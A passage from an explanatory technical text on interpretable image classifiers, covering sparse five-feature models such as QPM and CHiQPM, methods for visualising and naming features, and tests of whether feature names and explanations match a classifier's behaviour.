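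This loss separates features by their location in the image rather than their meaning. It would penalise separate features for a beak's colour and shape as redundant, but not separate features for the left and right wings. On CUB-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, it raised the accuracy of the 50-feature model slightly, from 83.4% to 84.0%. A measure of how much the features' locations differ rose much more, from 46.5% to 72.6%, but that measure is very similar to the loss. For ImageNet, the researchers skipped the first step and started from an already trained network.

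The last step, fine-tuning, matters most. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of the layer with 50 features from 44.8% to 72.8%. With all 2,048 features available and still five per class, it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 76.7%, slightly above the dense network. The 62.2% starting point was higher than the 58.0% from fitting a five-feature layer with a stronger penalty, probably because trimming a larger layer leaves bigger weights. So after fine-tuning, limiting each class to five features did not reduce accuracy, while limiting the total to 50 reduced it by about four points.

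That drawback is worth accepting because a network with thousands of features can reserve some of them for single classes. A feature that means "hummingbird" gives accurate predictions but a useless explanation, because it adds only that the picture looks like a hummingbird. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a sparse layer using only 1.1 features per class, with PyTorch's newer weights for ResNet-50, was already 66% accurate on ImageNet. An analyst would learn almost nothing from reading such a layer.

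### How 50 features can separate 1,000 classes

Fifty features are too few to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own, so the classes have to differ in their combinations of features. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features from 50, about 2,000 times the number of classes. In principle, even 13 features would be enough, since they allow 1,287 combinations of five.

However, sharing features can make classes harder to tell apart. With five features for each of 1,000 classes, each of the 50 features serves 100 classes on average. If two classes have four features in common, the network has to distinguish them by the fifth, and one unclear reading can be enough to confuse them. Reducing the total number of features would also mean that each had to suit more classes. *Take 5* found that accuracy falls slowly as this total shrinks, then steeply below a point that depends on the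 dataset.

### Choosing features and assignments together

The SLDD-Model's weights can have any size and either sign, which makes classes hard to compare. Some classes have one positive weight and one extremely negative weight, so their description depends mostly on what is absent. On ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues found 14 pairs of classes whose weights were more than 99% similar.

Their Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, or QPM, removes these complications. Every class has exactly five features, every one of those features has a weight of 1, and there is no bias. If $S_k$ is the set of five features for class $k$, the logit is just

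$$z_k(x) = \sum_{j \in S_k} f_j(x)$$

When two classes share four features, those four add the same amount to both logits, so the remaining feature of each class decides between them. In one QPM trained on ImageNet, the Rottweiler and Doberman classes differ only in a feature for the head.

The SLDD-Model first picks features and then assigns them to classes. QPM does both at once, by solving an optimisation problem in which every unknown is 0 or 1. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the model keeps feature $j$, and let $w_{kj}$ be 1 if class $k$ uses it. The program looks for the values that give the largest

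$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j} a_{kj}\,w_{kj}\,s_j \;-\; \sum_{i}\sum_{j} r_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j \;+\; \sum_j p_j\,s_j$$

The solution must keep exactly 50 features, assign exactly five to each class, and give no two classes the same five. The problem is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns together.

The first sum rewards assigning features to classes they correlate with, where $a_{kj}$ is the correlation, over the training images, between the value of feature $j$ and the label "class $k$". The second sum penalises similar features, where $r_{ij}$ measures how closely the correlations of features $i$ and $j$ agree across all the classes. The researchers set small values of $r_{ij}$ to zero, so the penalty falls mainly on near-duplicates. The last sum rewards features that respond to a small area of the image.

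Suppose a program has to keep three of four features and assign two of them to each of two classes from a larger dataset. The correlations are illustrative.

| Feature | Hummingbird | Bee |
|---|---|---|
| Red plastic | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Glass tube | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Beak | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Stripes | −0.20 | 0.60 |

Without the penalty, the best choice is red plastic, glass tube and stripes. Hummingbird gets red plastic and glass tube, and bee gets stripes and red plastic, for a total of 1.69. Replacing glass tube with beak lowers the total to 1.65. But red plastic and glass tube have almost the same correlations, so the penalty for keeping both makes beak the better choice.

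The example also shows two weaknesses. Red plastic stays in the model because the program favors correlated features, whether they are core or spurious. And because bee must have a second feature, the program assigns it red plastic, though the correlation is only 0.10. During fine-tuning, that feature has to support both classes, so it might come to respond to something in both kinds of photograph, such as flowers, or to two unrelated things.

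On the bird photographs, adding the similarity penalty raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.0%. It also lowered the average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour from 33.9% to 22.7%. The bonus for small areas made little difference to accuracy.

Solving the full problem exactly is too slow, so the researchers start with looser constraints and add the ones that the solution violates. For ImageNet, this takes about 11 hours on an ordinary processor. Three days of computing on a stricter version for the bird data improved the objective by 0.5%, but the resulting models were 0.1 points less accurate, so the shortcut seems harmless. Everything after dense training takes about 71 hours for ImageNet, compared with 118 for the SLDD-Model.

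### Variants of the design

Q-SENN (2024) came between the SLDD-Model and QPM. Its non-zero weights all have the same size but can be positive or negative. Training alternates between fitting the layer and fine-tuning the features. This table compares the models on birds, Stanford Cars (196 kinds of car) and ImageNet. All the models use ResNet-50, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | Features in total | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
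|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse layer, frozen features | 807 to 1,627 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 50 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

The SLDD-Model's 72.7% comes from a later comparison; the original result was 72.8%. Q-SENN is 0.1 points ahead of QPM on ImageNet, but it uses negative weights for some classes, and these weights are harder to interpret. They can also be useful. If every bird species in a dataset except one had a black beak, the shortest description of that species would be "no black beak", which QPM cannot express.

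CHiQPM (2025) makes more classes easy to compare. Pairs of classes that share all but one feature are rare in QPM, so CHiQPM adds a constraint that forces classes with similar features in the dense network to form such pairs. But when two classes share four of their five features, the usual classification loss can separate them only through the fifth. In the paper's example, the training signal for that feature was about 4,000 times as strong as for the shared ones. A feature meant to detect a red eye could then start responding to anything else typical of the species.

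To counter this, CHiQPM adds a Feature Grounding Loss, which rewards a high average value for the five features of the correct class and a low average for all the others. Because the loss uses averages, it pushes every assigned feature equally. CHiQPM also sets negative feature values to zero. The new loss mainly shortens the explanations. Without it, accuracy on birds stayed at 85.3%, but the share of features active in a typical photograph rose from 22.3% to 39.9%.

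CHiQPM can also output a set of classes when its prediction is uncertain. It uses conformal prediction, which uses separate labelled images to adjust the size of these sets so that they contain the right class at a chosen rate, called the coverage. CHiQPM orders the features by strength and groups the classes that share the strongest ones with the highest-scoring class. If a photograph clearly shows a black neck but not the eye, the output might be a set of black birds. These sets make sense to a reader, but they can be larger than necessary. For 85% coverage on ImageNet, they contain 4.58 classes on average, compared with 1.87 for a standard method that includes every class above a probability threshold.

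DINO-QPM (2026) applies QPM to DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels. Zimmermann and colleagues leave DINOv2 frozen and train a small network on top of it to convert the model's description of each image patch into new features. They average these features over the patches and again assign five of 50 to each class. Because the network computes features for each patch, an analyst can see where in the image a feature responds. Two further losses keep the features from responding to scattered bits of background.

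DINO-QPM was more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2's output. On birds, its accuracy was also more than 10% higher than that of a dense classifier that used the averaged patches. These results show that an analyst can get a five-feature model from a large network without retraining all of it. They don't show that sparsity itself improves accuracy, because DINO-QPM's small network gives it an advantage over a linear classifier.

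### Splitting features that have several meanings

Each feature in the QPM for ImageNet contributes to 100 classes on average, and people could hardly name anything that matters equally to 100 classes. Such features are often polysemantic, like many neurons in ordinary networks. In the QPM for birds, one feature responded strongly to a red eye when the choice was between two similar cowbird species, but much less reliably across all the species, because it also responded to other things.

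MonoQPM (2026) splits such features without retraining the network. For each feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues go through these steps.

1. Take the training images that the model classifies correctly and whose class uses the feature.
2. For each image, record in what share of positions each channel in the earlier layers is active. Only the sign of the activation counts, not its size.
3. Compress these records to one number per image, using PCA and then a method that looks for the direction that best separates the classes.
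4. Fit several bell curves to the numbers and choose how many to use with a standard criterion that penalises extra curves. Each curve stands for one concept.
5. Assign each class to the concepts that its images fall under.

The idea is that images can activate the same feature by different routes through the network. If gulls take one route and sparrows another, the numbers form two clusters. On ImageNet, the method found an average of 4.93 concepts per feature, so an analyst would have to name about 250 concepts instead of 50 features.

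To check whether the splits were real, the researchers trained models on a mixture of the bird and car datasets. The models used some features for both birds and cars, and MonoQPM separated the two perfectly in three kinds of network, without information about which classes were birds and which were cars. This is good evidence that the clusters reflect something in the network, although birds and cars are far easier to separate than two groups of birds.

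The main test of MonoQPM measures prediction sets, the lists of classes that the model gives for an image. If a feature responds to both gulls and sparrows, a picture of a sparrow also raises the logits of gulls, and the set needs more classes to reliably include the right one. MonoQPM removes the feature's contribution to classes that use a different concept of the same feature. On ImageNet, it reached 88% coverage with sets 66% as large as those of the original QPM, and its top answer stayed the same by design.

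That result depends on how the sets are built. The researchers used Adaptive Prediction Sets, which add up the probabilities of the most likely classes and so are very sensitive to small scores for unlikely ones. A measure that covers all coverage levels fell by about 20% with this method, from 20.46 to 16.45, but by only 4% with the probability threshold, from 9.73 to 9.33. The original dense network did far better, scoring 5.49 and 2.15, so splitting the features recovers only part of what the compact model lost. Splitting also worked less well on a transformer, probably because that network doesn't use the on-off activation function that splitting relies on.

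MonoQPM decides which concept is present from the class with the highest logit among those that use the feature. If the model mistakes a sparrow for a gull, the explanation will therefore show the gull concept, even if the image activated the feature through the sparrow concept. Because the concept's name follows from the prediction, it can't serve as independent evidence for it. The researchers suggest reading the concept from the internal activations instead, which would fix this.

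### A new model, not an explanation of the old one

A QPM is easier to read, and its mistakes can be predictable. The QPM that tells Rottweilers from Dobermans by the head confused them when the head was hidden or the pose was awkward. Its description of a third breed, the black and tan coonhound, includes the head features of both, and it confused the coonhound with the other two breeds when mainly the head was visible. These cases are illustrations the researchers picked, so they don't show how many of the model's errors follow from its class descriptions.

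But none of this explains the original network, because fine-tuning changes the features, and the two models can rely on different evidence even when their accuracy is similar. The clearest example comes from TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset with artificial backgrounds. Each species always appears in front of the same type of scene in the training images, but the scenes are random in the test images. The second column gives accuracy on the ordinary photographs for comparison.

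| Model | Ordinary birds | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 84.2 | 33.8 |
| Sparse layer, frozen features | 75.0 | 35.6 |
| SLDD-Model | 82.2 | 62.6 |
| Q-SENN | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| QPM | 82.9 | 64.7 |

The dense network and QPM are 1.3 points apart on ordinary birds but 30.9 points apart when the backgrounds are misleading. An analyst who inferred from the QPM that the dense network relies mostly on the bird would be badly wrong. The sparse layer on frozen features is much closer to the dense network on the misleading images, so it is the better guide to that network's faults, despite its lower accuracy.

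The same result favours QPM for someone who is free to choose a classifier, because QPM loses little accuracy and relies less on the background. It still relies on the background to some extent, since its accuracy drops 18 points when the backgrounds are misleading. Changing the program's bonus to favour features near the centre of the image raised accuracy on TravelingBirds to 68.9% but lowered it by half a point on ordinary bird images.

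An analyst investigating a classifier already in use should keep its features fixed. A five-feature model makes more sense before deployment, when developers can retrain the network and test the model they will use.

### Why five?

The number five comes from psychology. In a 1956 paper, George Miller estimated that people can consider seven things at once, plus or minus two. *Take 5* treats this as an upper limit for an explanation and aims for the low end, five, so that everyone can follow the explanation.

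This is a reasonable argument for short lists but a weak one for exactly five. A reader with an explanation on the page doesn't have to hold it all in mind. The reader also has to compare the winning class with its rivals, so the number to count is how many features differ between them, not how many are in one list. Two classes with five features each give the reader ten to consider if they share none, but only two if they share four. By this reasoning, CHiQPM's overlapping lists should help readers more than cutting each list from six features to five.

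The argument also relies on counting each feature as one item. With about five features per class and nearly five concepts per feature, a class in the ImageNet QPM can involve about 25 possible meanings before anyone splits the features into separate concepts. A list of ten features with one meaning each might well be easier to understand.

A better reason to use five features per class is that the fine-tuned models in *Take 5* were about as accurate with five as with more, but less accurate with fewer. The number could differ for other tasks, and the CHiQPM bird classifier described earlier uses only three.

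None of this replaces a test with people, and the main experiments on these models don't include one. *Take 5* marks the questions about human participants on its checklist as not applicable. The later papers rely on computed measures, such as whether a feature is clearly on or off, or whether a class's features respond to different places. CHiQPM scores 75.0% on another of these measures, which checks whether species that people describe similarly also share features, compared with 47.9% for QPM. Part of that gain comes from a constraint in CHiQPM that makes similar classes share features.

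These metrics measure properties that should help a reader, but they don't show that anyone understands the model better. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the five features of each dog breed and asking them to predict which new photographs the model will get wrong. Comparing lists of three, five and ten features would also show whether five is a good number.

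## Visualising and naming the selected features

After ranking or fitting, an analyst has a short list of features identified only by number. For example, feature 1456 in the adversarially trained network that Singla and colleagues used responds to the buckles on purses, but the network has no label for it. To name a feature, the analyst has to look at what activates it, usually starting with photographs that activate it strongly. If those photographs fit more than one name, heatmaps, altered photographs and synthesised images help the analyst choose.

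### Photographs that activate the feature

The analyst sorts images by the feature's value and looks at the top few. Singla and Feizi show people the top five images that the model assigns to one class. This works for questions about that class, but it can hide the feature's other meanings. For the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower, the top images from the clock class would presumably all show clocks. Sorting the whole dataset as well takes little extra time.

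Singla and Feizi checked whether a feature name based on only five photographs also fits other images. For each of 160 spurious features, they took the 65 images in the class on which the feature was most active. They showed crowd workers the top five and the bottom five of these, with heatmaps, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. For 152 features, or 95%, most workers said yes. But 65 images are only the top 5% of an ImageNet class, so the check doesn't cover the moderate activations at which names often fail.

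Some people also need more than five examples. When Singla and colleagues tested their tool with 14 machine learning practitioners, four could describe the features for only one of the two groups of images they inspected. Some features combined several things, such as sky and wires. With others, the four couldn't see how the feature's value related to what was in the image. They wanted to see more images before settling on a description.

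### Heatmaps show where the feature responds

The photographs that activate a feature most strongly usually have several things in common. In one case from Singla and colleagues, they all contained sky, water and ground, any of which could have caused the activation. A heatmap showed that the feature responded to the ground.

Heatmaps are easy to make for a network like ResNet-50, where each feature is the average of a 7 by 7 grid. The analyst takes the grid from before the averaging, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the photograph and lays it on top in colour. If $m_j(p)$ is the value at position $p$ in the grid of feature $j$, the rescaled value is

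$$\frac{m_j(p) - \min_q m_j(q)}{\max_q m_j(q) - \min_q m_j(q)}$$

Because of the rescaling, every heatmap has a bright spot, even if the feature is barely active in that photograph. The analyst should therefore print the feature's value next to the heatmap.

Each principal component mixes many neurons, so it has no grid of its own. Neuhaus and colleagues make heatmaps for the components with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the neurons' grids by their effect on a chosen score, in this case the component's contribution.

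Heatmaps can't help identify a cue that has no specific location in the image. Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples, and warn that their method may miss such cues altogether.

### Amplifying the feature in a photograph

A heatmap can also cover two things. Singla and Feizi show a photograph of a cougar behind wires in which the heatmap covers both the cougar and the wires. This is partly because the grid is coarse. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, much wider than a wire.

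To find out which of the two mattered, they changed the photograph itself. A feature attack is an optimisation that alters an image to raise the value of one feature:

$$x' = x + \underset{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ f_j(x+\delta)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. At each step, the program computes how each pixel affects the feature's value, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. Singla and colleagues use 500 steps. This makes whatever the feature responds to more prominent, in this case the wires.

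The same technique helps when a feature's heatmaps are inconsistent. For one feature, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The attack amplified the limbs and tail, which suggests that the feature responds to long, thin shapes like these and not to the whole animal.

Singla and colleagues asked 312 crowd workers to describe features from photographs, heatmaps and feature attacks shown together. The study covered 1,200 visualisations and collected 5,971 answers. Workers chose the heatmaps as the most helpful view in 43% of answers, the feature attacks in 18%, and both in 32%. They rated most of the features fairly easy to describe, but this doesn't show that their descriptions were right, because a misleading picture can also be easy to describe.

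### Starting from grey

Feature visualisations are images that an optimiser produces to activate a chosen feature. Neuhaus and colleagues rank components using feature visualisations that start from plain grey. These images also help with naming, because anything recognisable in them comes from the optimisation. The researchers allow only a small total change because feature attacks can drive a feature to excessive values.

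Such an image helped correct the name of the hummingbird component. The component's top training photographs showed feeders, which suggested the name "bird feeder", but the synthesised image also contained parts of red flowers. Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted nine million photographs from another collection by the component's value and looked for ones without a hummingbird that four classifiers still labelled "hummingbird". Many showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the component apparently responds to something the two have in common. The collection contained few hummingbird feeders, so flowers may matter less than these results suggest, but "bird feeder" is clearly too narrow. The training photographs couldn't reveal this because they came only from the hummingbird class.

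### Why adversarially trained models give clearer pictures

The optimiser can use any change that raises the feature's value, including changes nobody can see. In an ordinary network, faint patterns spread over many pixels can raise that value greatly. The optimiser finds these patterns first, so the result looks like noise.

Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity. It chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

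$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $h_\theta$ is the network, $\ell$ is the loss and $\rho$ is the largest change allowed. For every training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner step looks for the small change that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the network to classify the changed image correctly anyway. A network that relied on faint patterns would do badly in this training, because the inner step would exploit them. Once the network has stopped relying on them, the optimiser has to make visible changes to raise a feature, such as adding stripes or feathers.

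For ordinary models, researchers get readable pictures by restricting the optimiser. Wong and colleagues use a software library that penalises rapid changes from pixel to pixel and favours patterns that still activate the feature after the image is slightly transformed. For adversarially trained models, they find that adjusting the pixels directly is enough to get readable pictures. A pattern produced under the restrictions may reflect them as much as it reflects the feature.

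An analyst studying an ordinary classifier could instead inspect an adversarially trained, or robust, one, but the two are different networks. A robust ResNet-50 of the kind Neuhaus and colleagues used is only about 57% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76% for an ordinary one, so the two must often decide differently. Their features also don't correspond by number, so feature 1456 in one is not feature 1456 in the other. A name found in the robust network is therefore only a hypothesis about the ordinary one. The flower and feeder photographs support such a hypothesis, because three of the four classifiers that labelled them "hummingbird" were ordinary models. But Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs for that agreement, so the photographs show that the models share the fault, not how often it occurs.

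Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid the substitution for sparse autoencoder units. They work with ordinary image models such as DINOv3, which describe an image as a list of activations for each patch. To see what unit $m$ stands for, they change the activations $a$ of the patches where it is active:

$$a' = a + (\gamma - 1)\,h_m\,d_m$$

Here $h_m$ is the unit's value and $d_m$ is its direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the unit's contribution, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate network, trained to rebuild images from such activations, then turns the modified activations into a picture. For one unit, the top photographs all showed flying birds with pale tails, so the unit could have been responding to the tail's colour, the bird's pose or flight. Increasing the unit's contribution turned the tail white, which suggested that it responds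 to colour.

These pictures depend on the rebuilding network, which can add details of its own. Gu and colleagues found that units for single patches responded to the edits in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. An analyst should therefore measure the unit's value on each altered picture before using it to name the unit.

### Word clouds for text

Feature attacks don't carry over well to text because a sentence, unlike an image, can't be changed gradually into another. Wong and colleagues instead make word clouds using LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME normally explains a classifier's output for one input, but they use it to explain the value of one feature.

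1. For each validation sentence, delete words at random many times and record the feature's value each time.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the value from which words are present. Each word's weight estimates how much it raises the feature in that sentence.
3. Average each word's weights over all the places where it occurs.
4. Show the 30 words with the highest averages, with larger type for higher weights.

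In symbols, a word $w$ that occurs $K_w$ times gets the score

$$\hat\beta_w = \frac{1}{K_w} \sum_{i=1}^{K_w} \beta_{w,i}$$

where $\beta_{w,i}$ is its weight at the $i$-th occurrence.

The method exposed a problem with an ordinary dense layer in a classifier of film-review sentences, where the feature with the second-largest weight for "positive" responded to negative words. The top features in the sparse layer responded to positive words.

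Averaging loses context, however. Suppose "not" has a weight of +0.8 in "not bad" and −0.8 in "not good". Its average is zero, so it doesn't appear in the cloud, although the feature depends on it in both phrases. Rare words, on the other hand, can rank too high. An actor's name that occurs once, with a weight of 0.9, would outrank "wonderful" with an average of 0.7 over 50 sentences. These numbers are illustrative, but the published procedure doesn't prevent either result. A minimum count would keep out most accidental words, and reading the sentences with the highest feature values would show the role of words like "not".

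LIME also works on images. It divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, hides some of them at random, and estimates how much each patch raises the feature's value. The result looks like a heatmap, but a heatmap instead shows where the feature's grid is active. Wong and colleagues illustrate each feature with only the photograph that activates it most, and report that other photographs gave similar results.

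### Automatic names

A person can name 50 features in an afternoon, but some autoencoders have tens of thousands of units, so several methods use other models to write the names.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) takes names from a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. The method has three steps.

1. Use CLIP, the model that links images with text, to score how well every word fits every image in a large collection.
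2. Run the same images through the classifier and record the neuron's value for each one.
3. Choose the word whose scores best match the neuron's values.

The definition of a match is important. Simple cosine similarity worked badly, probably because it gives too much influence to the many images that barely activate the neuron. A better measure compares how well a word fits the neuron's strongly activating images, $B$, with how well it fits images in general:

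$$\log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $p$ comes from CLIP's scores and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the measure penalises general words. Without the second term, a word such as "photo" could win because it fits every image. The version that worked best also counts each image in proportion to how likely it is to belong in $B$.

The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. To check the names, Oikarinen and Weng used the network's output neurons, whose correct names are the class labels. On a scale where 1 means an identical meaning, the method's names scored 0.53 on average. MILAN, a model that Hernandez and colleagues trained in 2022 on people's descriptions of strongly activating images, scored 0.28. Output neurons are an easy test, though, because the classifier was trained to match each one to a named class. The names were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly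 chosen neurons.

The choice of images also affects the names. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the ImageNet photographs with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the score for output neurons fell from 0.53 to 0.37. An analyst looking for a feeder neuron should use a collection that contains feeders.

Most of these methods give each feature one name, which suits polysemantic features poorly. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that can give a language model's feature several names. It collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then names each cluster from the 20 excerpts that activate the feature most, with the most activating words marked. OpenAI had earlier labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's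 descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

The method always makes five clusters, so their number doesn't show how many meanings a feature has. The similarity of the clusters' names is the better guide. If all five mean nearly the same thing, the feature probably has one meaning, at least among its strongest activations.

An automated agent can also test a name before assigning it. MAIA, which MIT researchers presented in 2024, gives a vision-language model tools for finding images that activate a neuron and for generating or editing others. To test whether a neuron responds to bird feeders, the agent can generate an image of a feeder without a bird, measure the neuron's response and revise the description if needed.

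### Real photographs against synthesised images

A picture of a feature should help people predict what will activate it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested this on Inception V1, a standard image network. Participants saw reference images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

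With synthesised reference images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With real photographs they were right 92% of the time, answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline.

In the second experiment, with 23 participants, they varied the number and kind of reference images.

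| Reference images | Real photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 91% | 72% |

More images helped in both cases, but helped more when they were real. Experts did no better than lay participants. Features that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations weren't significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

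The task was easy by design, because one of the two new photographs came from the top of the feature's range and the other from the bottom. The results are therefore close to the best that people could do. They are also weak evidence about synthesised images from adversarially trained networks, which are usually clearer.

### Pictures that don't match the feature

A synthesised image can also misrepresent the feature. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered an ordinary network so that its visualisations showed pictures of their choosing, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.4 percentage points. A different alteration gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy. A developer could therefore deceive an outside auditor who relied on such pictures. Photographs aren't completely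 reliable either, because other researchers have shown that a developer can manipulate which ones activate a feature most.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception V1, since most analysts study unaltered networks. They synthesised an image for each output neuron, fed it back into the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those of real photographs of the same class. A score of 1 meant that its activations were as similar to theirs as those of another photograph of the class, and 0 meant that they were only as similar as those of a photograph of another class. The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. A synthesised cat can therefore activate the "cat" neuron without going through most of the steps by which the network recognises real cats.

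They also proved that this kind of picture can't guarantee an understanding of a feature. A synthesised image shows roughly where the feature reaches its maximum, but knowing that location is almost no help in predicting the feature's values elsewhere. Without strong assumptions about the network, nobody can use the maximum and minimum to be sure which of the two a new image's value will be closer to.

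This proof covers the worst case, and the 82% accuracy of Borowski and colleagues' participants shows that synthesised images from a real network do contain useful information. Both results fit Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualisations to come up with ideas, not to confirm them. For example, the red flowers in the hummingbird image suggested that flowers mattered, and real photographs then confirmed it.

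### Scoring a written description

A plausible description of a feature can be wrong, so researchers have developed ways to score descriptions against the feature's behaviour. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* generates new text that fits a description, runs it through the model and compares the feature's activations with those for ordinary text. The score is the AUC, which here is the share of pairs of matching and ordinary text in which the matching text activates the feature more.

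For GPT-2 XL, the best of each feature's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85. The best of five guesses will look good partly by luck. The best of five still scored 0.65 when the researchers swapped in descriptions written for other features, and 0.68 when they had the language model describe clusters of random sentences. The real descriptions are clearly better, but an analyst who compared them with a baseline of 0.5 would overrate them. The average of all five real descriptions was only 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the swapped ones, so many of the names that PRISM writes are weak.

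Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a multiple-choice test to check descriptions of units from medical scans. A vision-language model described each unit from five of its top images. In a separate run, the same model received those images with five descriptions, four of them written for other units, and ranked the descriptions by how well they fitted. It ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 units from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, a medical model, compared with 20 of 100 expected by chance.

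This test is weaker than it looks because the judge saw the same images that the description came from. A good description of any five images would pass, even if the unit responded to something else in them. New images that activate the unit would make a better test. The 100 units were also the most coherent, by the researchers' own measure, of more than 3,500 that were more coherent than chance. No medical expert checked the names.

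The test by Gu and colleagues is harder because it uses new photographs. They selected pairs of photographs that the image model represents similarly overall but that differ strongly in one unit's value. They then asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, to identify which photograph activates the unit more, using different kinds of evidence. The table gives its accuracy for units from DINOv3, where guessing would score 50%.

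| Evidence | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same, plus altered images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| The same, plus photographs with low activation | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding photographs with low activation helped most, raising accuracy by six to seven points for birds and cars. This agrees with the human results from 2020, in which weakly activating images also made the task easier. The altered images helped less, and on ImageNet they lowered accuracy. Written descriptions did worse than the strongly activating photographs in all three columns, although the same model had written them from such photographs. A name leaves out details that the pictures show, so it should always come with a few examples.

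These results may not carry over to spurious cues. Gu and colleagues left out units with more than 20% of their activation on the background, which is where many such cues appear. They also used a language model as the judge, and people might use the evidence differently.

### A routine for naming a feature

The following routine combines the methods that did well in these tests. It is written for images, but it also works for text if you replace the heatmaps with word clouds.

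1. Look at 20 or more strongly activating images, from the whole dataset as well as from the class. If they fall into clearly different groups, name each group separately.
2. Use heatmaps to see which part of each image matters, and write down every name that still fits.
3. If several names remain, try a feature attack or a synthesised image. Treat anything new in the result as another possible name.
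4. Look at images from the rest of the feature's range, including moderate, weak and zero activation. Note the value below which the name stops fitting.
5. Search for counterexamples of both kinds, meaning images that fit the name but don't activate the feature, and images that activate the feature but don't fit the name.
6. Score the remaining names on images that played no part in choosing them, and compare the scores with those of names borrowed from other features.
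7. Record the best name with its score, its range and the images that contradict it. If no name does clearly better than the borrowed ones, call the feature "unclear".

Counterexamples work best when they distinguish between the possible names for a feature. Suppose an analyst can't decide whether the hummingbird feature responds to feeders, to the colour red or to red flower shapes. Four photographs without birds, with illustrative values, are enough to compare these names.

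| Photograph | Feature value | Fits "feeder" | Fits "red" | Fits "red flower shape" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red feeder with flower-shaped openings | 2.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain glass feeder | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Red flower | 1.6 | no | yes | yes |
| Red car | 0.2 | no | yes | no |

The AUC for a name is the fraction of pairs, each with one photograph that fits the name and one that doesn't, in which the fitting photograph scores higher. For "feeder" this is three of four pairs, an AUC of 0.75, because the glass feeder scores lower than the red flower. For "red" it is two of three, or 0.67, and for "red flower shape" it is all four, or 1. A real test would need many more photographs of each kind, but even these four show that "feeder" wrongly includes the glass feeder and leaves out the red flower. An analyst who kept that name would expect errors on plain glass feeders, where the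 feature barely activates, and would miss the risk that the classifier labels a red flower "hummingbird".

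## Testing whether the explanation matches the classifier

Suppose an analyst reports that the classifier labels a photograph "hummingbird" because of the feeder. This report can be wrong in three ways, and a test that catches one can easily miss the others. The feature the analyst calls "feeder" may have little influence on the decision. The name may be wrong because the feature responds to red flowers instead. Or the analyst may have taken the explanation from a sparse layer, while the original classifier weighs the same features differently.

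### Predicting the classifier from five features

Researchers can test an explanation as a whole by asking people to predict the classifier's behaviour from it, a method they call simulation. Wong and colleagues did this with paid online workers. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, and the workers didn't know which one.

1. The researchers picked five features at random from those with a substantial weight for the class, meaning more than 5% of the largest weight.
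2. They showed the workers a synthesised picture of each feature, with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. They ranked the test photographs by the probability that the classifier gave to the class. They then drew one photograph from the top 0.01%, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th.
4. The workers chose the photograph that best matched the five pictures. The right answer was the one to which the classifier gave the highest probability.

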